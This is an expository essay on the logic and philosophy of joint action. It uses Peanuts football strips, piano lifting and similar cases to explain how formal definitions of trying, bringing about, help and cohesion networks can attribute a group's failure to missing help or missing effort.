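# Why joint action fails: missing help, missing effort and whose omission is the cause

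## Acting together, trying and omitting: the notions needed

A joint action is something two or more agents do together towards one outcome, such as lifting a piano or painting a house. Philosophers of action ask what makes these actions joint rather than simultaneous, and logicians look for rules precise enough to apply to groups of people and groups of artificial agents. Joint actions often fail, and to find out who, if anyone, is responsible for a failure, we need to know what each partner did, tried to do and left undone.

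Charles Schulz's comic strip *Peanuts* (1950–2000) contains a failure of this sort that has become proverbial. Lucy holds a football upright on the ground, Charlie Brown runs up to kick it, and she pulls it away at the last moment, so he lands on his back. The Charles M. Schulz Museum dates the idea to 1951 and says Schulz returned to it nearly every year. The early versions differ in ways that will be useful. According to Cracked's *Good Grief*, a history of the joke, another girl, Violet, held the ball in November 1951, but the coming kick scared her and she ran off. Lucy first held it in November 1952, so tightly that Charlie Brown tripped over it. She first pulled it away in December 1956, after promising him a hundred million dollars if she did.

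Lucy once kept her word to Charlie Brown. She had promised never to pull the ball away again if he recovered from an illness, and in *Peanuts by Charles Schulz for July 31, 1979* (Schulz, 1979), he holds her to it. Two days later, as Goellner notes in *Charlie Brown's Greatest Misses*, a dated list of the strips, she keeps the ball in place. He misses it and kicks her instead.

### Two ways to fail

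A joint action can fail because the outcome does not occur, or because the outcome occurs but the group did not bring it about. Let p stand for "somebody kicks the ball". In these strips p is false, because nobody kicks it. Now suppose that Lucy pulls the ball away, it rolls across the grass and a stranger kicks it. Then p is true, but Charlie Brown and Lucy have still failed, because they did not bring about the kick.

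Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, takes the football strips as a worked example and describes the failure in the wider way: it is false that Charlie Brown and Lucy together bring it about that Charlie Brown kicks the ball. That covers both kinds. Troquard also rules that a group may not rely on outsiders to count as acting together, so nobody can credit the pair with a stranger's help. (With Troquard's choice of outcome, which names Charlie Brown as the kicker, the stranger would have to do the holding. If Lucy walked off and her brother Linus took over the ball, Charlie Brown might well kick it, but he and Lucy would not have done it together.)

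Two hunting stories in Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, show the same gap in cases of success. In the first, two hunters from villages on opposite sides of a mountain set out after the same bear, each unaware of the other. Both shoot when it comes into view, and the two shots together kill it, though neither would have done so alone. In the second, two friends from the city go hunting together, wait in a tree and shoot, with the same result. Only the friends seem to have acted jointly, although the shots and the outcome are the same in both stories, so the outcome alone does not show whether people acted jointly.

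### Joint action, part and omission

Butterfill and Sinigaglia explain the difference by what they call a collective goal. Each villager's shot had the bear's death as its goal, but the two shots together had no collective goal. The friends' actions did have one, because some state, structure or situation coordinated them in a way that would normally help the outcome to occur. Since the coordination only has to be of a kind that normally helps, actions can have a collective goal that they never reach. Butterfill and Sinigaglia deliberately leave open what does the coordinating. Many philosophers require shared intentions, but they want a definition that scent marks among foraging bees could also satisfy.

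People disagree about such cases more than one might expect. Butterfill and Sinigaglia report that somebody in the audience disputes almost every contrast they draw, and that some insist the villagers act jointly as well. In the football strips, if Lucy means all along to pull the ball away, nothing coordinates her movements with Charlie Brown's towards a kick, and one could argue that there was no joint action to fail. When asking who is responsible for what, it is better to start from the partners' arrangement, such as the one between Charlie Brown and Lucy, whether or not both of them meant it.

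An arrangement gives each agent a part, which is what that agent has to do for the joint action to succeed. In the football case, Lucy serves as the tee by holding the ball steady, while Charlie Brown runs up and kicks it. Troquard borrows this division of labour from the philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid.

An agent omits to do something when it could have done it but does not. When Lucy fails to hold the ball, she omits to hold it. So does Linus if he is standing by and could have reached down, even though nobody expected him to. The definition leaves open whether an omission must go against some expectation before it matters. It does require ability, so Lucy does not omit to hold the ball if her hands are tied.

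Three relations between an agent and a failure are easily confused. To *cause* a failure is to make a certain difference to what happens, which a gust of wind that topples the ball can do as well as Lucy can. To be *responsible* for it is to be an agent who has to answer for it. To be *to blame* is to have fallen short of what one owed in the matter one answers for. Charlie Brown ends up on the ground three times, and the plausible causes include Violet's flight in 1951, Lucy's grip in 1952 and Lucy's trick in 1956. But it would be harsh to blame Violet for taking fright, and Lucy seems guilty of clumsiness at most in 1952, whereas in 1956 she broke a promise.

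Troquard defines responsibility narrowly, as the fact of bringing something about, and blame and reward depend on it. Responsibility is easy to assign when a lone bank robber is caught in the act. It is harder to assign with a gang, because the gang may be responsible for the robbery when no single gangster is. The narrow notion has a further drawback for failures, which becomes clear only once we define "bringing about" exactly.

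### The logic of bringing it about

Logicians have studied that phrase for several decades. Their language is ordinary propositional logic, with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), plus two operators for every agent i. E_i p reads "i brings it about that p", and A_i p reads "i tries to bring it about that p". Beyond the laws of propositional logic, Troquard needs only these principles:

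- E_i p → p. What an agent brings about is true. If Charlie Brown brings it about that the ball flies, it flies.
- ¬E_i ⊤, where ⊤ is any tautology. Nobody brings it about that Lucy either holds the ball or does not hold it.
- If p and q are provably equivalent, then so are E_i p and E_i q, and so are A_i p and A_i q. One may swap a description for another that is logically the same.

An earlier paper by Bottazzi and Troquard, *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, includes one more principle, that an agent who brings about p and brings about q thereby brings about both together.

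Because nobody brings about a tautology, the logic cannot allow a general inference from bringing about p to bringing about "p or q". If the inference held for every q, it would hold when q is ¬p, so anyone who brought about p would also bring about the tautology "p or ¬p". It would follow that nobody ever brings about anything. Bottazzi and Troquard also reject the inference with an example: somebody who brings it about that a letter is in the post has not, just by that, brought it about that the letter is in the post or in the fire.

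The idea behind the ban, which Bottazzi and Troquard trace to Aristotle, is that action concerns what could have been otherwise. Logicians disagree about how strong this requirement should be. Some early logics of agency required that p would have been false without the agent's conduct; a weaker proposal required only that p might have been false. The logician Dag Elgesem thought even this too strong. In his example, his one-year-old son is learning to eat with a spoon, and Elgesem watches, ready to put the food into the boy's mouth if he misses. The boy gets the spoon into his mouth. Surely he has brought it about that there is food in his mouth, even though there would have been food in it anyway.

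If Elgesem is right, as Bottazzi and Troquard think, then E_i p does not entail that p depended on i. We would then need a separate test for causes, in addition to the operator, to determine whether the failure of a joint action depended on a particular partner.

The position of the negation also matters. ¬E_i p means that i does not bring about p, while E_i ¬p means that i makes p false. The second claim is much stronger. Given the axiom that whatever an agent brings about is true, E_i ¬p entails ¬p, which entails ¬E_i p, but neither converse holds. When Lucy snatches the ball away, she brings it about that Charlie Brown fails to kick it. If she had merely stayed at home, it would be much less clear that she brought about his failure, although she would equally have left her part undone. Many failures result from things nobody did, so an account that equates responsibility with bringing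 about, and is therefore confined to E_i ¬p, may leave no one responsible for them.

By the same axiom, one of the two kinds of failure from the football field includes the other. If p is false, then E_G p is false too, where G is the pair. If p is true, E_G p may be true, as after a proper kick, or false, as when the stranger turns up. So ¬E_G p holds in every case of failure, but ¬p holds in only some of them.

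The logic leaves out time, so it cannot express that Charlie Brown was already in the air when Lucy moved the ball. Bottazzi and Troquard think the simplicity gained justifies this limitation, and that the approach is especially suited to judging after the event whether an agent was responsible. But the limitation matters in cases where one partner reacts to what the other has just done.

### Why neither operator implies the other

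In the strip where Lucy kept her word, Charlie Brown tries to kick the ball but it stays where it is, so A_i p can be true while p, and hence E_i p, is false. He also brings it about, without trying to, that his foot hits Lucy, so E_i p can hold without A_i p. Bottazzi and Troquard note more generally that people bring things about by mistake.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who does something on purpose, and succeeds, must have tried. Many think so, and hold that even moving a finger involves trying to move it, however little effort it takes. Wittgenstein wrote that he does not usually try to raise his arm when he raises it, and others in his tradition keep the word "try" for cases with some doubt or difficulty in them. Bottazzi and Troquard do not take a side. They leave the principle E_i p → A_i p out of the logic, and anyone who wants it can add it.

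### What it is to try

The axioms hardly constrain A_i. They allow an agent to try for something impossible, or for p and ¬p at once. To explain what makes it true that somebody tries, Troquard follows Emiliano Lorini and Andreas Herzig, who connect the operator with Severin Schroeder's analysis of trying in *A logic of intention and attempt* (2008). On Schroeder's analysis, saying that an agent tries expresses an outside observer's judgement that the agent is exercising its control towards some end and may not succeed.

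Lorini and Herzig's own logic treats trying as something internal to the agent. A forerunner of it, *Introducing Attempt in a modal logic of intentional action* (Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi 2006), takes attempt as the basic notion and defines action in terms of it. Every basic action has preconditions, such as a free leg for kicking a ball. An attempt is an action if its preconditions hold and a failed action if they do not. An agent attempts something exactly when it has the goal of attempting it, and it always believes that it is attempting it. In the paper's example, a person tries to raise an arm. If a rope holds the arm down, it moves a few centimetres and the action partly fails. If the arm is paralysed, the attempt fails completely and nobody else perceives it.

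The two approaches differ on that last case. An observer who sees a motionless person has no grounds for judging that she tried, while for Lorini and colleagues the attempt took place. Ludwig's *Let me go and try* explains how the paralysed person can try without a special inner event called a trying. On this account, "she tried to raise her arm" is short for "she did something with the intention of raising her arm", and the "something" need not be an action; it is enough that she set the intention going. Ludwig also distinguishes trying from preparing. Buying a can of paint for the house is not yet an attempt to paint it, and by the same reasoning Lucy is not yet trying to hold the ball steady when she carries it out to the field.

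The observer's version is more practical for sorting out a joint failure, since whoever apportions responsibility is normally an observer. Its risk, which the other accounts make plain, is that a partner who tried but left no trace of it will look like one who never tried.

With this much in hand, four conditions that all leave an agent's part undone can be told apart:

- *Not trying.* Lucy, with the ball in her hands and the kick on its way, does nothing towards letting it happen.
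- *Trying half-heartedly.* The operator A_i has no degrees, so an observer has to decide whether a feeble effort counts. Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, draws the line strictly: an attempt is the choice that maximises the chance of success, given what the agent believes the others are doing at the same moment. Suppose Charlie Brown believes that Lucy will hold the ball, and that a full run-up would give him nine chances in ten of hitting it and a stroll five in ten. If he strolls, he has not attempted the kick in this sense at all.
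- *Trying and failing.* Charlie Brown on August 2, 1979.
- *Being unable.* Lucy with her hands tied. Inability does not exclude trying, as the paralysed arm shows, but it does exclude omission.

Half-heartedness is related to a disputed case, in which someone intends to try without intending to succeed. Lorini and colleagues conclude that this is possible from a story in which Brett promises Belton fifty dollars for attempting a chess problem, solved or not. Belton has a reason to try but none to succeed. Ludwig discusses a similar offer, a million euros for trying to run a mile in under five minutes, but resists the conclusion. If trying involves intending to succeed, the money is also a reason to form that intention. On Ludwig's view, a runner who only goes through the motions has not tried and has not earned the million. Partners who expect praise for effort are in much the same position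 as Belton, and an observer will often be unable to tell whether they intended to succeed.

### Two partners, four combinations

Most of the difficulties in attributing a joint failure already arise in the smallest model, which has two partners with one part each. L stands for "Lucy does her part", C for "Charlie Brown does his", and p for "the joint action succeeds", so p is true exactly when L ∧ C is true. Each partner either acts or omits, which gives four combinations.

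| | Charlie Brown acts | Charlie Brown omits |
|---|---|---|
| **Lucy acts** | success | failure |
| **Lucy omits** | failure | failure |

The model makes three simplifying assumptions. Both partners are able to do their parts, so whoever does not act omits to. Acting means doing one's part, so there is no separate cell for the honest miss of 1979. The ball moves only if these two partners move it, so the model excludes failures in which the outcome occurs by other means.

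Lucy's usual trick belongs in the lower left-hand cell, where Charlie Brown runs up but she doesn't hold the ball. The outcome would have changed if she had held it. In the upper right-hand cell, Lucy holds the ball but Charlie Brown doesn't run up, and the outcome would have changed if he had. In the lower right-hand cell, Lucy lets go of the ball and Charlie Brown never starts his run, so the ball would still not be kicked if only one of them had acted differently.

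## What it is to help a partner

When Charlie Brown runs up and Lucy does not hold the ball, he lacks her help. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether people have a duty to help each other, but analytic philosophers, as Bottazzi and Troquard point out, have written little about what helping is. Their own definition covers help that succeeds. Agent i successfully helps agent j to achieve p if i brings it about that p holds if j tries to achieve it, and j does try:

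[i:j]p = E_i(A_j p → p) ∧ A_j p

### The definition, clause by clause

A light with three buttons, which Bottazzi and Troquard use for a related purpose, illustrates the definition. The light is on exactly when somebody presses button 1 and somebody presses at least one of buttons 2 and 3. Agent i controls buttons 1 and 2. Agent j controls button 3 and tries to turn the light on by pressing it. Let p stand for "the light is on", and suppose that i presses button 1, j presses button 3 and nobody presses button 2.

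The clause E_i(A_j p → p) describes what i does, which is to make a conditional true. Pressing button 1 does not turn the light on, but it ensures that j will succeed if j tries. In classical logic, the conditional means "j does not try, or p holds", so i could also make it true by talking j out of pressing anything. That would hardly be help, so the definition also needs the clause A_j p, which requires that j does try.

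That successful help implies p takes two lines to prove:

1. Whatever an agent brings about is true, so E_i(A_j p → p) gives A_j p → p.
2. The other clause gives A_j p, and from these two p follows.

The proof also implies that if p is false, nobody has successfully helped anybody to achieve it, however hard they worked. When Lucy kept the ball in place in 1979 and Charlie Brown missed it, she did everything he had asked of her, but she did not successfully help him to kick it. For such cases Bottazzi and Troquard have a tentative version, A_i(A_j p → p) ∧ A_j p, in which the helper only tries to secure the conditional. In their example, agent i throws juggling balls at the buttons from a distance. A ball may miss, so p no longer follows from the formula.

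In the original example the light is on, but it would be odd to say that either i or j turned it on, because button 1 does nothing without button 2 or 3, and button 3 does nothing without button 1. The logic allows for this, since [i:j]p is consistent with ¬E_i p ∧ ¬E_j p. Even when p is true, the fact that j tried does not entail that j brought p about. The formula does not entail that i brought p about either, because i brought about the conditional, and E does not extend to what follows from an agent's achievement together with other facts. Troquard gives this as one reason for calling the formula a definition of assistance, because the success can come from the two agents together.

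Sometimes the helper does so much that this description no longer fits well. If i notices that j wants the light on and presses buttons 1 and 2, then for all practical purposes i has turned it on. Bottazzi and Troquard leave open whether the logic should contain such a principle. At the other extreme, a partner guarantees only that p will hold if j brings p about. They call this faked assistance and prove that nobody can give it effectively, because "if j brings p about, then p" is already a law of the logic and nobody brings about a tautology.

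### Standing ready

In Elgesem's example, a one-year-old learning to use a spoon tries to get food into his mouth, and his father sees to it that the food gets there if the boy tries. Both are true at every attempt. When the boy misses, his father puts the food in. Bottazzi and Troquard call such help *decisive*, meaning that the person helped does not bring about the result himself. When the boy gets the food in himself, his father doesn't move, but by their definition he has still helped. They say the same of someone who sees her partner about to open a door and reaches for the keys in her own pocket, but whose partner opens it first.

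Bottazzi and Troquard define help as readiness to supply whatever the other person's attempt turns out to lack, which may be nothing. Many people would say that the father was *ready* to help rather than that he helped. Bottazzi and Troquard's definition also makes it harder to find out who helped, because a lack of this kind of help shows only when something else goes wrong too. Whether the father helped with a successful spoonful depends on what he would have done after a miss, and until there is a miss, a father absorbed in his newspaper looks much the same as one who is ready to help.

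Elgesem's own point was that the boy feeds himself even though he would have been fed anyway. To explain what control the boy has, Bottazzi and Troquard borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Martin Fischer. Suppose a faulty car turns right whether the driver steers right or left. A driver who steers right has *guidance control* of the turn, because the turn comes from what she does with the wheel. She lacks *regulative control*, because she could not have made the car go left. The boy guides the food into his mouth in the same way. Bottazzi and Troquard regard help as a weak form of guidance control over a situation in which somebody else is acting. The father, for example, does not force-feed his son or make him want to eat. Strong control over another person would be E_i E_j p, where i brings it about that j brings p about.

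"Decisive" here means only that j did not bring p about, so p might have been true anyway for some unrelated reason. Bottazzi and Troquard therefore add a stronger property, "strongly decisive", which requires that the helped agent's conduct occurs together with p being false. But successful help implies p, so it can never be strongly decisive. We would like to say that p *would have been* false without the helper, but a logic without time or counterfactuals cannot express this.

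Responding to somebody's attempts is not always help. In rush-hour traffic, driver R tries to move into the left lane, and driver L, who is already in it, speeds up slightly whenever R tries. Let m stand for "R's car is in the left lane". Then

E_L(A_R m → ¬m) ∧ A_R m

is true, and by the same two-line proof R stays out of the lane. L has the same kind of weak control as the father and uses it against R's attempt. Lucy's trick of 1956 has this form, since her snatching the ball away is timed to his run-up. Had she wandered off and forgotten about him, she would have failed to help him without thwarting him.

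### Must the helper mean it, and must the other accept?

The philosopher Raimo Tuomela gave a more demanding definition in 2000. In Bottazzi and Troquard's adaptation, a helps b with a goal that b has acquired autonomously if and only if a intends to contribute to b's achieving it, a carries out that intention, and b accepts this. If you are struggling with several bags and let a stranger carry one for you, the stranger helps you in this sense. Tuomela thought the definition too strong. Bottazzi and Troquard drop the requirements of intention and acceptance, so people can help by accident or without the other person's agreement.

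Bottazzi and Troquard use an own goal to argue that help need not be intended. An attacker shoots, and the ball bounces off a defender into the net. On Tuomela's account this is not help, because the defender did not intend to contribute and the attacker did not accept a contribution. Bottazzi and Troquard think it is help, because of all the places on the field, the defender chose the one that turned the shot into a goal. It is doubtful, though, that their own definition counts this as help.

 

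The definition requires the defender to bring it about that the attacker scores if he tries. Following Elgesem, Bottazzi and Troquard explain bringing something about as guiding one's activity towards an end. The defender was presumably guiding his towards keeping the ball out. If so, he did not help on their account either. People do say he "helped" the attacker, but they also use the word that way for a gust of wind.

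The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello supply a better case. In their studies, an adult drops an object and can't reach it, and infants of 14 to 18 months walk over, pick it up and hand it back. Whether this counts as help on Tuomela's account depends on whether a toddler's impulse is an intention. Bottazzi and Troquard need not decide that, but another of the experiments raises a difficulty for them. An adult carrying magazines bumps into the closed doors of a cabinet, and the child opens them. The adult may only have been acting. If he was not trying to get the doors open, the clause A_j p is false and, on their account, the child did not successfully help him.

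For such cases Bottazzi and Troquard introduce *subjective help*, in which the helper's belief replaces the other person's attempt. With Bel_i for "i believes that", the formula becomes

E_i(Bel_i A_j p → p) ∧ Bel_i A_j p

Subjective help still implies p, so the doors do open, but it does not imply that anybody was trying to open them. In a Norwegian television advertisement for a chocolate bar, a jogger stretches after his run with his hands against his sports car, which is parked near a cliff. A passing truck driver thinks he is trying to push the car over the edge, jumps out and pushes it over. The driver's conduct fits the formula for subjective help, but it is not successful help, because the jogger was not trying to lose his car. It also fails Tuomela's definition, because there was no such goal to contribute to and no acceptance.

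Acceptance makes more difference when the goal is real. Bottazzi and Troquard cite a study in which three-year-olds, asked for an object unsuited to the experimenter's ultimate aim, overrode the request in favour of something they thought better. That looks like help with the ultimate aim but not with getting the requested object, so we have to say which p the help is for. Suppose a proud partner would have refused all help. If helping requires acceptance, nobody could have helped him, so nobody omitted to, because an omission requires ability. If helping doesn't require acceptance, a partner who could have stepped in anyway did omit to help, and whether the expected refusal excuses her is a separate question.

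Tuomela also meant the word "autonomously" to exclude cases where a forces a goal on b and then "helps" with it. Bottazzi and Troquard agree that help is not coercion, but both clauses of their formula are true when a robber forces a clerk to try to open a safe and holds the torch so that she succeeds. The formula needs a further condition on how the attempt came about to exclude this case.

### Does acting together require help?

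In "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave help a central place in joint action. Hoffman's *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003) lists the features Bratman started from: the participants respond to each other, and they are committed to the joint activity and to supporting each other in it. They must also intend to carry out the activity through individual plans that mesh.

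Bratman tested the commitment to support with an example of two singers. Each intends that they sing a duet, expects the other to get the notes right and coordinates with the other accordingly, but neither would help if the other stumbled. Neither stumbles, and they sing the duet. Bratman held that they sing it together intentionally, but that theirs is not a shared cooperative activity. So even on his view, people can act jointly without being disposed to help each other. In *Two faces of our idea of acting together*, he explains that in his larger project he seeks only sufficient conditions for acting together, and he treats what the participants owe each other as a separate question.

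According to *Helping Others in Interaction* (Salice and Satne, 2020), Bratman holds that cooperation commits people to helping because of what their own intentions rationally require. Suppose two colleagues, Alba and Simon, each intend that they write a paper together, and Alba notices that a conclusion in Simon's half does not follow. Her own intention will fail unless she repairs the argument, so it would be irrational for her to do nothing. She knows that the repair also serves Simon's intention, but she need not intend to serve it, just as someone making mayonnaise may knowingly make a mess of the kitchen without intending the mess. Salice and Satne call this *indirect* help. Help is *direct* when the helper intends to contribute to the other person's goal. Alba would need a further motive, such as liking Simon, to help him directly.

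This pressure lasts only as long as the intention does. A singer who would rather abandon the duet than rescue her partner can abandon it without being irrational, which may be why Bratman's singers can be so unhelpful.

Salice and Satne think that groups with a single collective intention are different. Suppose Alba and Simon's village has decided to build a bridge, with Alba listing the materials and Simon finding suppliers. If Simon gets stuck, his problem is part of the village's problem, so in intending to solve the village's problem, Alba intends to solve his. Neither may drop out just because the other has, whereas Alba could give up the paper without fault if Simon did. The argument assumes that to intend a whole is to intend its parts. But Simon's half is also part of the paper that Alba intends them to write, so her help with the paper would seem to be direct as well. To explain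 why it is not, Salice and Satne have to rely on the village having one intention, whereas Alba and Simon have one each when they write the paper.

Salice and Satne apply the distinction to the toddlers. Warneken and Tomasello attribute the early helping to an innate altruistic tendency, and place joint activity with complementary roles later, at around 18 months. Salice and Satne suggest that the younger children may already see the adult's unfinished action as something "we" are doing. In support, they cite findings that 14-month-olds more readily cooperate with and imitate adults of their own cultural group. These findings also fit an altruism that favours one's own group, so they do not settle whether helping comes before acting together.

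Salomone-Sehr, in *Cooperation*, denies that even cooperation requires a willingness to help. In his counterexample, another duet, contestants in a singing competition perform in pairs, but the judges mark them individually on their ability to sing in unison. As rivals they have no desire to assist each other, yet they surely cooperate while they sing. On Salomone-Sehr's account, people cooperate when their activities interlock in the service of a common purpose and nobody undermines another's agency, for instance by coercion or exploitation. Blomberg, in *Intentional cooperation*, likewise starts from a minimal requirement that the participants do not physically force each other.

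The example may contain more help than Salomone-Sehr allows. If one singer drifts off the beat, the other has a selfish reason to adjust, since her own mark depends on their singing in unison. Adjusting also indirectly helps her rival. The disagreement with Bratman is also narrower than it seems, because Salomone-Sehr accepts a further notion of "full cooperation" that does require willingness to help.

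Computer scientists who design teams of software agents have met the same range of cases. In *A Tuning Machine for Cooperative Problem Solving*, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge contrast researchers proving a theorem, who check on each other's progress and help when needed, with spies who each know only their own task and perhaps not even the goal. They count both as cooperative problem solving, though the spies are an atypical case. Their formal definitions of a team's commitment require a plan that would achieve the goal and, for every action in it, a member who has committed to somebody to perform it. The definitions don't require anyone to help a colleague who gets stuck. If the plan breaks down, the team can revise who has promised what to whom.

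Much of this dispute concerns help beyond one's own part. Bratman's singers refuse to give such help, but when they perform, each sings her own notes correctly and so arguably brings it about that the other's attempt at the duet succeeds. In Bottazzi and Troquard's sense, then, they do help each other. Charlie Brown needed only this kind of help from Lucy, whose part was to hold the ball. A partner who does her own part and then watches the other flounder has withheld help beyond her part, and whether she owed it depends on their arrangement. Rivals in a contest may owe each other no such help, while an organisation can, as Salomone-Sehr suggests, include a duty to assist colleagues in its members' roles.

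## Breaking a joint failure down into missing help and missing trying

Troquard defines group action in terms of help between members. A group brings about p when the right members successfully help the right others to achieve p. Help is successful when the helper ensures that the other will succeed if they try, and the other does try. If the group fails, some of that help was missing, so at least one of these two conditions was not met.

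### Cohesion networks

Who has to help whom depends on the task. When three people lift a piano, each has to help the other two. Troquard records such requirements in a *cohesion network*, a set of arrows between subgroups. For lifters 1, 2 and 3, the network is:

- {1} ⇒ {2, 3}
- {2} ⇒ {1, 3}
- {3} ⇒ {1, 2}

An arrow may start or end at any subgroup, including a single member, except the empty group or the whole group. Every member must belong to a subgroup at the start or end of some arrow, so a pair can have a network with just one arrow, from Lucy to Charlie Brown.

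The ban on arrows to or from the whole group keeps the definition from being circular. In another of Troquard's networks for three people, 1 helps 2, and 1 and 2 together help 3. For that, 1 and 2 must together bring it about that the piano goes up if 3 tries. This is again something a group does, so the pair needs its own network. Suppose that network has one arrow, from 1 to 2. Then 2 must try to ensure that the piano goes up if 3 tries, and 1 must bring it about that 2 succeeds if 2 tries. Both conditions are about individuals, and every statement about a group can be reduced to statements about individuals in finitely many steps. Troquard uses this to show that an algorithm can decide which formulas are theorems.

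Often several networks would suit the same group. Whoever applies the logic chooses which ones to admit, and two definitions do the rest:

- *Bringing about.* E_G p is true exactly when, in at least one admitted network for G, [C₁:C₂]p is true for every arrow C₁ ⇒ C₂.
- *Trying.* A_G p is true exactly when every member of G tries to bring about p.

Help between groups has the same two clauses as help between individuals.

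Troquard describes earlier work in AI and social philosophy as explaining a group's cohesion by its members' abilities and mental attitudes. For instance, the members divide the goal into subtasks, intend to carry them out and trust each other to do so. A cohesion network contains only help, not intentions or trust. The help doesn't have to benefit anyone else, so gangsters robbing a bank can have a good cohesion network.

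### Did the bystander do it too?

Suppose Lucy holds the ball and Charlie Brown kicks it, while Linus sits on a bench reading. According to Troquard, Kanger and Kanger's 1966 logic implies that the three of them brought about the kick, as do nearly all logics of "seeing to it that", which are closely related to logics of "bringing it about". In these logics, whatever a group does, every larger group that contains it does too.

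This makes it useless to ask which group was responsible, since the answer always includes the group of everybody. Sergot (2008), in *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, calls the property "hopeless" and tries to remove it by requiring that no smaller group would have been enough. Belnap and Perloff's *In the realm of agents* had already distinguished plain joint agency from a strict kind, in which every participant is essential. If a group is strictly agentive for an outcome, no larger group is.

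That goes too far in the other direction, as Sergot's example shows. Three people push against a spring-loaded door to keep it shut, and any two of them would be strong enough. If a group counts as keeping the door shut only when no smaller group within it would be enough, then each of the three pairs keeps it shut but the three together do not. Sergot also considers a stricter condition, which requires that the door might have opened if any one member alone had acted differently. No group meets this condition. Sergot finds that result natural and satisfactory, though most onlookers would surely say that the three held the door shut together.

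In Troquard's logic, when a group brings about an outcome, some larger groups containing it may also have brought it about, but others have not. If Linus stays on his bench, he neither tries for the kick nor brings anything about, so no arrow standing for successful help can connect him to the others, and the trio of Lucy, Charlie Brown and Linus did not bring about the kick. But suppose Linus also holds the ball, although Lucy could have held it alone. If the admitted networks include one in which Lucy and Linus each help Charlie Brown, then the trio and the pair of Lucy and Charlie Brown may both have brought about the kick.

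The logics also treat failure differently. In Sergot's opening example, two agents stand at either end of a table with a vase on it. One lifts and the other doesn't, so the table tilts and the vase falls and breaks. Sergot says that neither agent alone brought about the fall but that the two did so collectively, even if neither knew about the vase or the other agent. The fall was unavoidable given what both did, and could have been avoided if they had acted otherwise. By Troquard's definition, they did not bring it about together, because neither was trying to break the vase and so neither could successfully help the other to do it. If they had set out to lift the table, Troquard would say that they did not bring about the lift, and would look for the missing help.

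Sergot's responsible group contains both the agent who lifted and the one who did not. Looking for missing help lets us treat the two differently, but only once we know what they had set out to do. If they had agreed to leave the table alone, the agent who lifted would have broken the agreement.

### The football

Let k stand for "Charlie Brown kicks the ball", and let c and l be Charlie Brown and Lucy. Because Troquard is looking for reasons for the failure, he prefers not to commit himself to one network and admits all that meet the general conditions. For a pair he counts three: Lucy helps Charlie Brown, Charlie Brown helps Lucy, or each helps the other. (The conditions as he states them would also allow arrows from a person to himself, but the count of three leaves these out.)

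The derivation is short:

1. The pair brings about k exactly when [l:c]k is true, or [c:l]k is true, or both are. The third possibility adds nothing to the other two.
2. So the pair fails exactly when neither successfully helps the other: ¬E_{c,l} k ↔ ¬[l:c]k ∧ ¬[c:l]k.
3. By the definition of help, ¬[l:c]k is equivalent to ¬E_l(A_c k → k) ∨ ¬A_c k.
4. Likewise, ¬[c:l]k is equivalent to ¬E_c(A_l k → k) ∨ ¬A_l k.

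In words, either Lucy did not ensure that the kick would happen if Charlie Brown tried, or he did not try. Likewise, either Charlie Brown did not ensure that the kick would happen if Lucy tried, or she did not try. We call E_l(A_c k → k) Lucy's *help condition* and A_l k her *trying condition*, and similarly for Charlie Brown. Someone who meets their help condition helps successfully only if the other person tries.

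The pair fails only if there are at least two of these four lacks, one from step 3 and one from step 4. The two may belong to different people, as when neither partner tries. Both may also be Lucy's, when she neither ensured that Charlie Brown would kick the ball if he tried nor tried for the kick herself. This is roughly how Troquard reads the strips. It seems obvious to him that Charlie Brown tries, so the missing help must be Lucy's. Lucy sometimes clearly doesn't try for the kick, and in those cases it doesn't matter whether Charlie Brown met his own help condition. He may well have met it, by making sure that he would kick the ball if she tried to let him.

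Now admit only the network in which each helps the other. The pair succeeds only if both [l:c]k and [c:l]k are true, so it fails if either is false:

¬E_{c,l} k ↔ ¬E_l(A_c k → k) ∨ ¬A_c k ∨ ¬E_c(A_l k → k) ∨ ¬A_l k

Any one of the four lacks is now enough for the pair to fail. We can also admit only the arrow from Lucy to Charlie Brown, the help that Troquard thinks their dialogue calls for. The pair then fails exactly when Lucy did not meet her help condition or Charlie Brown did not try, whether or not Lucy herself tried for the kick.

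When Charlie Brown ends up on his back, the pair has failed whichever networks we admit, because successful help implies k and every network has at least one arrow. The choice of networks changes the verdict only when he kicks the ball. Suppose he kicks it while Lucy holds it steady, but she holds it only because her mother told her to and doesn't care whether he kicks it. Lucy successfully helped him, so if we admit all three networks, the pair brought about the kick. If we admit only the mutual network, the pair failed, because Lucy did not try for the kick. We can't determine from the logic which networks to admit. That depends on what the two had arranged and on how much commitment we require of partners to count them as acting together.

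### The piano

For the three lifters, Troquard admits only the network in which each helps the other two. Let p stand for "the piano goes up". The arrow from 1 to the pair {2, 3} requires that 1 brings it about that p holds if the pair tries, and that the pair does try. A group tries when all its members do, so this becomes

E_1(A_2 p ∧ A_3 p → p) ∧ A_2 p ∧ A_3 p

The arrows from 2 and 3 give similar formulas. Removing repetitions leaves six conditions: each of the three lifters tries, and each brings it about that the piano goes up if the other two try. The group lifts the piano exactly when all six hold.

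Suppose the piano stays on the floor. Then at least one condition is missing, and which ones must be missing depends on who tried.

| Who tries | Missing trying conditions | Help conditions that must be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | none | those of 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1 and 2 | that of 3 | that of 3 |
| only 1 | those of 2 and 3 | none |

If 1, 2 and 3 all try and the piano does not go up, then "if 2 and 3 try, the piano goes up" is false. Nobody brings about what is false, so 1 did not meet the help condition. The same argument applies to 2 and 3.

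If only 3 doesn't try, the argument still applies to 3, because the other two tried and the piano stayed down. It no longer applies to 1. The conditional "if 2 and 3 try, the piano goes up" is true simply because 3 did not try, and 1 may or may not have brought it about. The same holds for 2. So only 3, who did not try, must have failed to meet the help condition, which is close to what most people would say about a shirker.

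If lifters 2 and 3 both sit down on the sofa, no lifter has two partners who try. All three conditionals are therefore vacuously true, and it does not follow that anyone failed to meet a help condition.

It also does not follow that anybody met one, because the agent has to bring the conditional about, and it can be true without her doing so. Lifter 2 perhaps met hers if, like the father with the spoon, she was ready to jump up as soon as the other two took hold of the piano. She surely didn't if she would have stayed on the sofa whatever happened. We can't tell from the six conditions which of these was the case.

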